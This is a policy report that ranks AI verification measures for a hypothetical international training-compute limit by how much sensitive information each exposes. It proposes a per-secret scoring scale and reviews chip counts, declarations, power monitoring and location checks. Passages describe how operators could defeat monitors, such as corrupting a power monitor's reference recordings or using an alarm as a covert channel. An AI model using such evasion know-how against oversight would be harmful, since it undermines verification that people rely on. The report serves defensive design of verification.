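# Ranking AI verification measures by how much sensitive information they expose

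## What is being checked, and what could leak

An AI verification measure is a procedure that one party, usually a state or an international body, uses to check whether another party has kept an agreed rule on artificial intelligence. Measures range from a form listing a country's data centres to direct access to a trained model. Each gives the inspecting party an answer on whether the rule was kept (the compliance answer), along with other information that the inspected party may have wanted to keep private. This other information is the measure's exposure. Exposure varies greatly between measures, so states negotiating over checks need a way to compare it.

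No treaty limits AI development yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither includes verification or enforcement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that goes further, in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn a broad governance goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check. A limit on scale is attractive in practice because it produces one of the most concrete claims in this field, that a training run used fewer than a given number of operations.

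Suppose two states agree that no training run may use more than 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One of them has a hypothetical site, the example cluster, with 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. The site runs a single training job for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the job could use at most about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That maximum is above the limit, so inspectors who know the number of chips and the length of the job still cannot tell whether the state complied.

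The laboratory replies that its chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, for a total of about 3.1 × 10²⁶. If that is true, the run is within the limit, which it would break only above an average of 64%. But the inspectors want proof of the 40%, so they need the laboratory's speed records, readings from its chips and perhaps its code. From those they also learn how well the laboratory keeps 100,000 chips busy, how often its hardware fails and how its engineers divide one model among the chips. Another article in War on the Rocks describes a similar case, a US–China rule that requires each side to declare any training run above a threshold. A monitor might ask about chip inventories, interconnections, utilisation, network traffic and the workload itself, and could learn from the answers how fast a state can mobilise computing power and which sites support national-security work.

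### How developers train and serve a model

A large AI model is essentially a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights fit into an architecture, which is the design that sets how many layers of calculation the model has, how large each layer is and how the layers connect.

Before training, the weights are random. A program feeds the model text, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The data mixture is the choice of what kinds of text to include, such as computer code, mathematics and pages from the open web, and in what proportions. Later phases of training teach the model to follow instructions and work through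 problems.

All of this is arithmetic, and the amount is fairly predictable. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. A common rule of thumb is therefore that training compute, the total number of operations, is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. (Some designs use only part of their weights on each token, and then only that part counts.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that training compute is a function of architecture and training data. The total can be sensitive, because anyone who knows it and the size of the model can estimate how much data the developer used.

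Chips rarely run at their peak for long because they wait for data from memory and for each other, and they stop when something breaks. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job uses. Engineers work to raise it to get more training from the same chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It depends on ideas, many of which take little compute to test. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that around half of the innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, or about 10²¹ operations. That is roughly one part in 300,000 of the example cluster's run. An inspector who reads such an idea in a rival's code could pass it to the rival's competitors, who can try it within days. Learning which ideas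 still work in a very large run takes far more compute, because many that do well in small experiments fail at scale. A laboratory's training logs contain much of that knowledge.

Once a model is ready, the developer serves it to users. Chips load the weights, process a user's prompt and compute an answer token by token. The weights no longer change, and the work takes only about two operations per weight per token. Serving matters for inspection because customers' text passes through the machines, so a site that both trains and serves holds secrets that belong to neither the developer nor its government.

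### The measures

Inspectors have nine main measures to choose from, which run roughly from the outside of a site to the inside of a model.

| Measure | What the inspecting party receives | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facility declaration | A list of sites, their owners and their capacity | Which data centres does the state admit to having? |
| Chip count | A tally of the chips on site | Are the declared chips there, and what is the most they could compute? |
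| Power and cooling readings | Meter data on electricity and heat | Did the site run hard, and for how long? |
| Chip telemetry | Readings that chips report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use | Were the chips busy, and did the work look like training? |
| Compute declaration | The developer's own total for a run | Does the developer claim to have stayed under the limit? |
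| Training-log audit | The dated record of a run: speed, errors, restarts | Does the record support the claimed total? |
| Code review | The programs that train the model | Does the software match the declared job? |
| Data inspection | The training data or samples of it | Does the data fit the declaration, in kind and in amount? |
| Weight access | The trained model itself | Is this the declared model, and what can it do? |

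The measures near the top are also the closest to being usable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits. Meters could run continuously, but a power meter cannot attest to anything internal to the computation, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. This protects the laboratory's information but also limits what inspectors can learn.

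A measure that reveals little may depend on one that reveals a lot. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to distinguish training from other work by power consumption alone if a well-resourced state wanted to deceive inspectors. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then record the power use of known jobs. A stronger method, compute accounting, has the operator keep a register of what its chips did and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a breach. Verifiers may re-run parts of the declared work to test the register, which requires a data centre that both sides trust with the code and data.

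More intrusive access does not always give a better answer. Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, and a complete copy of one model's weights would not reveal a second model at a hidden site. How much a measure exposes also depends on how it is carried out. Scher describes a form of code review in which an AI system screens the code and might report only findings relevant to the rule, so that no human inspector sees the rest. It is an open question whether the inspected state would trust the screener, and whether the inspecting state would trust that the screener saw all the code.

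### The secrets

The inspected party has seven kinds of secrets to protect: site and capacity, hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency, architecture and recipe, data mixture, capability and weights, and customer data.

Information about site and capacity is mostly a concern for governments. A rival could use a large cluster's location, power supply and spare room to work out what to target and how much computing the state could redirect in a crisis. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the tension between transparency and security most acute where basic facts like these could reveal other strategic information. Hardware efficiency covers utilisation, failure rates and the engineering behind them, as in the dispute over the 40%.

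Algorithmic efficiency, architecture and recipe, and data mixture are the developer's technical know-how. The recipe is the set of choices that turns a design into a working model, such as how much to adjust the weights at each stage of training. Developers already guard this know-how from parties friendlier than a rival state. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes withheld or limited access to information about how they built their models. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that outside evaluators generally get only "black box" access, which lets them question a model and read its replies but not see its data, algorithms or weights.

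Capability and weights belong together because anyone who has a model's weights has the model, including its capabilities. Even without the weights, knowing what an unreleased model can do is useful intelligence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) draws a parallel with chemistry, where a verifier who wants to repeat a test on a new molecule needs a physical sample, which gives away the structure that is the trade secret. The paper also gives an example of how much customer data a developer's records can hold. The Chinese company DeepSeek once left a database open to anyone, with over a million log entries that included users' chat histories. An inspector with access to serving logs would see similar data.

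Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that publishing industry-level figures on compute, data and architecture would hardly shift the balance, because most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand them. That may well be right, but the argument is less persuasive for one laboratory's current logs. It also implies that any exposure score should count only what the inspecting party did not already know.

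### Why access can sink an agreement

States negotiating arms control faced this problem long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the openness needed to prove compliance would also show the other side weaknesses to exploit. Such agreements are rare even though arming is expensive and two rivals could usually keep the same balance of power for less money. Fear of secret cheating does not explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by opening its territory widely enough.

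They model one state that may arm and another that may monitor it. A deal saves both the cost of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can use those savings to reward restraint. In simplified symbols, the first state will refrain from secret arming if

d × [p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ d × p × G − k

p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, t is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and S is the saving from the deal. G is what the state gains from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of arming, and d discounts the future. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward at stake times the chance of losing it, either because monitors detect the attempt or because it succeeds and everyone can see the new weapons. For a given temptation, the formula gives a minimum t, which Coe and Vaynman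 call the transparency requirement.

Spies and satellites sometimes reach that minimum without the monitored state's help, and the result is called a closed deal. Otherwise the monitored state must grant access, and a security requirement also applies. More access may improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, until it would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. This sets a maximum level of access, and an open deal can exist only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If access gave no advantage in conflict, the model predicts a deal even with imperfect detection, however strong the temptation to cheat.

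The severity of the trade-off depends on what is being limited and what else is nearby. Things that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods need closer inspection. A ban on weaponising nuclear material is therefore harder to check than a ban on producing it, because production takes large, slow plants. Other secrets may also be kept at the same site. In Iraq before 2003, the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein's life. The United States, which was backing attempts to overthrow him, would have learned from inspections of that office how to get past his protection. Iraq obstructed inspectors at such places even though it no longer had the weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections,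 which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks had run.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better design can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and any place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The later version gave inspectors access to one production facility, with a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The severity of the conflict also depended partly on perception, and it fell when the Soviet leadership came to believe that its military had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

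A compute limit probably requires an agreement that gives states some access to each other's data centres. Satellites can find a large data centre, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot reliably learn from outside what another state computes. They call the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how the overlap of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. The War on the Rocks article on training runs draws on their work to place AI clusters between missile silos, which are large and distinctive, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can produce beer or a weapon. A cluster is large and uses a lot of power, but it may serve paying customers, intelligence analysts and the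 armed forces in the same week, so the site may hold many secrets unrelated to the limit.

AI also changes which information matters in Coe and Vaynman's model, which counts only information that helps in a conflict or an arms race. Trade secrets have mattered less in past treaties, but under a compute limit they can have military value, because a state that learns how a rival made its algorithms more efficient gets more capability from the computing the limit still allows.

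Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off if it saw everything and reported only whether each side was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, but the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectorate in Iraq. Harack hopes software can take this role. Both sides would inspect a program, which would then run on the private data and release only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this, though Harack doubts the protections in today's chips would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break them.

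None of this helps if one side does not want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts willingness to bargain ahead of how to prove compliance. The War on the Rocks article questions whether that willingness exists, since a state that expects a lasting and decisive lead in AI has little reason to let anyone monitor it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the other side could secure such a state's restraint by offering a better settlement, but it is unclear what a rival could offer that would be worth giving up a permanent advantage.

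## How to score a measure's exposure

None of the main classifications of verification measures ranks them by exposure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by what a state needs before it can use them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) comes closest. It rates how invasive ten methods are for checking where exported American chips are, who has them and what they are used for.

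| Classification | What it sorts | Basis for sorting | Place of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | 10 methods | Whether a state can act alone, needs access or needs rules on hardware | Discussion in words |
| Baker and colleagues | 6 layers | Source of the evidence: the chip, devices attached to it, or people | Condition for inclusion |
| Scher and Thiergart | Mechanisms for 3 policy goals | The goal: locate chips, rule out a large training run, or authenticate a model's test results | Examples of limited outputs |
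| Scher | 28 mechanisms | Target of the monitoring, then an informal priority | One cost among several |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | 20 hardware mechanisms | Feasibility, and whether the mechanism monitors, verifies or enforces | Not a basis for sorting |
| Harack and colleagues | 5 families of agreement | How well states could verify the agreement | General trade-off with security |
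| Avellar and Grunewald | 10 export checks | Whether the check concerns location, user or use | Three-step rating of access |

Whether a measure needs permission is a poor guide to how much sensitive information it exposes. Wasil and colleagues list financial intelligence among the methods that need no permission, but warn that it may be disproportionately invasive. Mechanisms built into chips need the most agreement, yet they think these may protect privacy.

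Baker and colleagues consider only measures that could keep models, data and code confidential, so a reader cannot use confidentiality to tell their layers apart. Scher sets priorities by weighing privacy together with research needs, difficulty and effectiveness, so a reader cannot recover his assessment of privacy alone.

Avellar and Grunewald call a check invasive if it needs either entry to the premises or sensitive information about the company's operations, so their ratings don't measure exposure of information alone. An inspector who walks in and reads serial numbers from a sample of chips gets the top rating for invasiveness. An audit of cloud providers gets only the middle rating, although it draws on allocation logs, billing records and usage figures for each customer. Without entering the building, the auditor may still learn more about the customers than the inspector does. Avellar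 and Grunewald acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement. The ratings also concern companies that hold American chips, not rival states.

Their table suggests that a check can provide good evidence without deep access. They rate three checks as highly effective, each in a different access class. On-site inspection is invasive, a surprise request to send back a chip is relatively invasive, and timing how quickly a chip answers a trusted server is not invasive.

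### A scale for each secret

A measure may expose one kind of secret but not the others, so each of the seven kinds needs its own score. A scale from 0 to 4 is probably as fine as the evidence allows. A score of 0 means the inspecting party learns nothing new except whether the inspected party complied. Roughly, 1 means it learns a hint, 2 a usable estimate, 3 enough detail to save a rival serious work, and 4 the secret itself.

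| Secret | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and capacity | Region and rough size | Location and approximate capacity | Exact chip count, power supply and spare room | Full layout, weak points and any military use |
| Hardware efficiency | When the chips were busy | Average utilisation of a run | Utilisation and failures over time, chip by chip | The software and methods that keep the chips busy |
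| Algorithmic efficiency | A loose limit on the compute behind a model | The compute behind a model of known capability | Which techniques worked, and how well | Code or notes complete enough to copy them |
| Architecture and recipe | Model size within a factor of ten | Approximate size and general design | Most layer sizes and training settings | The complete design and recipe |
| Data mixture | Broad kinds of data | Total amount and rough proportions | Detailed proportions and main sources | The data, or a list complete enough to rebuild it |
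| Capability and weights | General level of ability | Scores on chosen tests | Free use of an unreleased model | A copy of the weights |
| Customer data | Total customer use | Use by each customer, without names | Named customers and their patterns of use | The text of prompts and replies |

The boundaries are matters of judgement, so two careful scorers could easily differ by a step. They will differ less if both follow the same procedure.

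1. Write down exactly what the measure releases and who receives it. The recipient might be the rival state, an international body, a private auditor or a sealed machine that both sides have examined.
2. Go through the seven secrets and list what a skilled rival could work out from that output.
3. Take away what the recipient already knows, and score what remains from 0 to 4.
4. Score the measure again as if everything the instrument senses had got out. If this second score is higher, put it after a slash, so that 0/3 means no exposure as designed and serious exposure if the protection fails.
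5. Note roughly how long the information would stay valuable, since some secrets lose their value within months.
6. Note whether the inspected party could undo the loss. An operator can change its guards' routine or move a job to another site, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights or a customer's messages.

### What an instrument senses and what leaves the site

Step 4 is necessary because instruments often sense far more than the verifier needs. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sampled one chip's electric current at 10 MHz, or 50 million samples in five seconds. Their detector worked almost as well after they thinned the recordings 256-fold.

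Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe that takes about 200,000 samples a second from one chip, or some 17 billion a day. His program turns these samples into an alarm that is either on or off. In his set-up the verifier holds the whole recording, but a sealed box on site could run the same program on data from the same sensor and send out only the alarm, which would expose much less information.

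The dispute over the example cluster's 40% utilisation shows how much the score can change. Suppose software reads every chip's utilisation once a second, to the nearest percentage point, but the inspectors only need to know whether the average passed 64%.

| Form of output | What leaves the site | Most it can carry | Hardware efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | All 7.8 × 10¹¹ readings | About 5 × 10¹² bits | 3 |
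| Averaged | One average for the run | 6.7 bits | 2 |
| Thresholded | For each of 90 days, whether the average passed 64% | 90 bits | 1 |
| Yes/no | Whether the run's average passed 64% | 1 bit | 0 |

The yes/no answer scores 0 because it is the compliance answer itself. A finished row would show it as 0/3, since the raw readings still exist on the site.

A bit is the amount of information in a yes/no answer when both replies are equally likely. The limits in the table follow from a theorem in *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) about programs that take a secret and produce an output:

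leak in bits ≤ log₂ N

N is the number of outputs the program could produce. An average in whole percentage points has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits. A yes/no answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit.

A yes-or-no answer usually carries less than one bit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a login screen that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. The reply is almost certain to be no, so on average it leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. Similarly, a finding of compliance carries little information if everyone expected it.

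The number of outputs also limits how much a rival can gain from what it learns. *Bayes Security* (2020) describes a result known as the "miracle" theorem, which holds whatever the rival knew before and however it values the secret, as long as no outcome counts as a loss. For an output with N possible values it implies

expected gain afterwards ≤ N × expected gain before

Suppose the rival learns a yes/no answer, and let V be the most it could expect to gain by acting on what it knew before. It can now choose one action for yes and another for no. Either action, taken regardless of the answer, would bring at most V on average. The share of that gain from the yes cases alone, or from the no cases alone, cannot be larger than the whole. The rival's expected gain with the answer is the yes share of the first action plus the no share of the second, so it is at most 2V.

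This protects a large secret well. If a rival has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a model's full design, one yes/no answer raises that chance to at most two in a million. But there is no protection for a secret that is itself a yes or no, such as whether a laboratory has abandoned a technique on which the rival is about to spend a year. Such a secret fits in one bit, so the inspecting party learns all of it if the question asks for it directly.

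Average leakage can also hide a serious risk. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* holds that a useful theory of leaks must provide appropriate security guarantees. *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) compares two programs. The first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals about an eighth of the secret's bits. With a 64-bit secret, both leak about eight bits on average, but a rival has at least a one-in-eight chance of guessing the secret after running the first program and only about one in 7 × 10¹⁶ after running the second. A code audit that usually shows the inspectors nothing but occasionally opens a complete file resembles the first program, so its score should reflect the exposure of the complete file.

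Two outputs can be ranked without scoring if inspectors could calculate one from the other. The calculated output can never expose more than the one it came from, whatever the inspectors knew beforehand. Inspectors could calculate the average from the raw readings, and the yes/no answer from the average, so those three have a fixed order. They could not calculate the 90 daily answers from the run's average, or the average from the daily answers. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) points out that with outputs like these, either can leak more, depending on how likely each value of the secret was at the start. The scores of 2 and 1 in the table are therefore a judgement about what a rival would find useful, and the output with more bits has the lower score.

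### Where scoring goes wrong

Adding up the seven scores is a mistake because they only give an order, and the step from 3 to 4 may be far larger than the step from 0 to 1. A measure that gives a hint about each of four secrets would total 4, and so would a measure that reveals customers' messages and nothing else. Comparing two measures secret by secret is safer. One measure exposes less than another if none of its scores is higher and at least one is lower. If each measure scores lower on some secret, somebody has to decide which secret matters more, and a developer and its government may well disagree.

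Scorers may also forget what is already public. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can make out details smaller than a metre and could identify specialised cooling units. A capable rival would therefore probably learn nothing new from the declared location of a site as large as the example cluster, so it would score 0. The declared location of a small, unmarked site could score 2. A state without good intelligence would learn more from either declaration, which is another reason to name the recipient before scoring.

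Inspectors may be able to learn more from a measure than the negotiators intended. Suppose they may ask whether the run's average utilisation was above a certain percentage, and may choose the percentage themselves. Each answer is only yes or no, but by halving the range each time, they can find the average to the nearest percentage point in seven questions. The measure looked like the one in the last line of the table, but it exposes as much as reporting the average, so it scores 2. To prevent this, the agreement has to fix the question and how often anyone may ask it.

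Repetition also increases how much a monitor can expose. An alarm that reports every second whether it is on or off could carry up to 7.8 million bits over the 90-day run. It would carry far less if it stayed silent throughout, but a dishonest design could use up to that full capacity to send out other information. Measures can also reveal more in combination than their individual rows suggest.

A measure can also score low on exposure because it does little. Avellar and Grunewald rate tracing chips through export documents as non-invasive but low in effectiveness, partly because companies can forge the documents. Kimpson's monitor has a less obvious weakness, which is that it learns what permitted work looks like from reference recordings of the operator's own chips, and the operator may try to corrupt those recordings. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows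 that set the alarm's threshold. The monitor then missed every window of one run in which training shared the chip with declared work, and it raised no false alarms that might have revealed the fault. Testing the monitor with ordinary training would not have revealed it either, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of that training.

A verifier who receives only the alarm cannot tell this silence from compliance. To find the fault, the verifier would probably need to examine the reference recordings or supervise how the operator makes them, and either would expose more sensitive information. Each row should therefore state, separately from the scores, which question the measure can answer and how an operator could defeat it.

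## Facility declarations and chip counts

A full facility declaration would give each AI site's location and owner, its power capacity, the types and numbers of its chips, and the layout of the network connecting them. Inspectors need the location to visit the site and the chip counts to work out how much it could compute. The network layout matters because chips training one model exchange data constantly, so 100,000 chips in unconnected halls could not easily share one job.

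*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes mandatory reporting, supplemented by supply-chain tracking, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which a state demands at short notice when it suspects a breach.

### Checking the numbers

Inspectors do not have to read 100,000 serial numbers. If an operator has secretly moved 1% of its chips elsewhere, a random sample of 300 entries from its list will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time:

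1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 chips to catch the removal of only 100 with the same confidence. They must choose the sample themselves and arrive before the operator can borrow chips from another site. They should also pick chips from the racks and check that they are on the list, because a sample drawn from the list can reveal missing chips but not undeclared ones.

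The state could give inspectors a cryptographic commitment to its list, a fingerprint that fixes the entries without showing them, and then reveal only the sampled entries. Inspectors would see 300 serial numbers instead of 100,000, though they would still need the total count.

Inspectors cannot find chips at undeclared sites by visiting declared ones, so they would also compare the declared totals with production and sales records. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data and visiting chip factories. They cite as one precedent Blue Lantern, a programme in which the US State Department checks buyers of American defence goods before and after shipment. They note that a state could avoid detection through customs data by making its own chips or using older ones. A gap in the totals would be grounds for suspicion but probably not proof, since chips break, change hands and sit in warehouses.

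### What a count can settle

Even a careful chip count of the example cluster gives only the ceiling of about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The laboratory claims 3.1 × 10²⁶, which is below the limit of 5 × 10²⁶, but the ceiling is above it, so the count alone cannot show whether the run complied.

A chip count alone can show that a site complied only if the site is too small to break the limit. That means fewer than about 64,000 chips like the example cluster's if a run lasts 90 days, or about 16,000 if it may last a year. Under a lower limit, fewer sites are small enough. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, which about 130 of these chips could reach in 90 days at full speed. A declaration that supports such a limit has to cover very small clusters, including many that satellites would not pick out, so it exposes far more than a list of the largest sites.

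The ceiling also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation estimates data centre size, uses the H100's peak 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about twice the 16-bit figure in the example. Epoch AI chose this format because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers. At 8-bit speed, the same 100,000 chips have a ceiling of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations and would exceed the limit if they ran at about a third of their peak speed. Unless the agreement specifies how to count 8-bit operations, the two sides could calculate different ceilings from the same declaration.

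### What is already public

Much of the information in a declaration would already be public. Epoch AI publishes estimates for 96 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, which have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The largest by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, or eleven example clusters. Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

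The analysts start from news, company statements and satellite images. In the images, they look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use this to estimate the power capacity and then the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit document. American operators usually need a permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

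Epoch AI reckons that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the same error applied to chip numbers, an outsider would put the example cluster between 71,000 and 140,000 chips. Even the low figure gives a ceiling of about 5.6 × 10²⁶, so the outsider doesn't need an exact count to know that the site could break the limit. The exact count becomes useful once inspectors have a reliable figure for utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the outsider's range becomes 2.2 to 4.4 × 10²⁶, which is within the limit. But for a run whose true total was 4 × 10²⁶, the range would extend past the limit, and the outside estimate could not show whether the run had broken it.

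The listed Chinese site in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) is close to the example cluster in size, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts. The analysts used signs of spinning fans and, in one case, cars parked outside to judge when each building in this Inner Mongolian complex began operating. They estimate that its capacity grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to its current level in August 2026. A state with its own spy satellites can probably produce better estimates.

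### What outsiders cannot see

Outside estimates are much less reliable about what is inside the buildings. Epoch AI often infers the chip type from what the owner was acquiring at the time. At Horinger, it estimates that Huawei installed two models of its own Ascend chips, but this is unconfirmed. Images do not show whether neighbouring buildings share a network or how many racks are empty. For some Horinger buildings, the analysts used a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole district.

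Some sites are hard to assess even from overhead images. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. When the analysts mistook one type of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model gave an unrealistic power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They also often cannot tell who uses a data centre, because rental deals between AI developers and cloud companies tend to be secret. Intelligence and military work would be at least as hard to identify. A complete declaration would have to list the sites used for such work, and omitting them would weaken the assurance it is meant to give.

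Smuggled chips create a different problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald on shipments of up to 10,000 chips, which front companies import legally into countries such as Malaysia, relabel and send on to China. If China declared the serial numbers of these chips, American investigators could trace who first bought them. China might therefore leave them out even if it respected the compute limit, and inspectors who found them would take the omission for cheating. The two sides could agree not to use declarations to enforce export controls, but it is hard to see how China would check that promise. Counts of domestically made chips are also sensitive, because they would show how well Chinese factories are coping with American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

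### Sabotage and targeting

Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026), this was the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports that Iran later declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets.

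Iran found those sites without any declaration, which suggests that hiding the address does little to protect a large commercial data centre. The layout is more worth keeping secret, because satellites show the generators but not how they are connected. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes attacks on cooling systems, power controls and suppliers, which can reduce a rival's computing and leave less evidence of who was responsible. A saboteur would want to know which pumps serve which hall, whether the main and backup supplies share a cable, and where the network has a single point of failure.

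Inspectors do not need floor plans or cable routes to count chips, so a declaration form could leave these out and give the address and the number of chips in each hall. But an inspector who walks through the halls will see some of the layout anyway.

A published address creates more risk for small, unmarked sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues adds to that risk because it provides for the coalition to disrupt forbidden AI development if needed. A state that doubted the coalition's restraint could reasonably see its declaration as a list of targets.

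### Location checks on chips

A chip can also help to prove where it is. In the method that Transformer describes, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times its reply, which includes cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away, unless somebody has extracted its secret key and put the key in a machine there.

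Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that locating a chip by timing its replies to a server protects privacy. That seems fair for a single reply, which reveals only the chip's approximate location. But using several servers could narrow the area, and frequent checks would show when the chip was switched off or disconnected.

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to use location checks against smuggling. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted site audits, certificates from American companies or timed signals. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not force companies to build in tracking technology or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed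 to put the act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip makers' group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, recalls Nvidia staff telling him privately that they could of course meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or comment on his account.

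Nvidia's later conduct makes the technical objection less convincing. It first offered Fleet Intelligence, software that can locate chips, as an optional product. Eastland reports that Nvidia will now require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that the American government can audit where the chips are. However, Nvidia says the software also reports utilisation and flags unusual power use and temperature, none of which is needed to check a chip's location.

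In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence has no backdoors or kill switches and cannot change how a chip behaves. Nvidia also plans to publish the code that Fleet Intelligence runs on customers' machines. China could then examine that code, but the readings would still go to an American company. A treaty between rivals would need servers that both sides trust and an equivalent feature in Chinese chips.

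### Scores

These scores assume that the rival state receives the result. As before, a figure after a slash applies if the protection fails.

| Form of the measure | Site and capacity | Hardware efficiency | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short declaration: address, owner, rough capacity | 0 for the example cluster, 2 for a small unmarked site | 0 | Leave out a site |
| Full declaration: exact chips, power supply, network design | 3 | 1 | Leave out a site or some of its chips |
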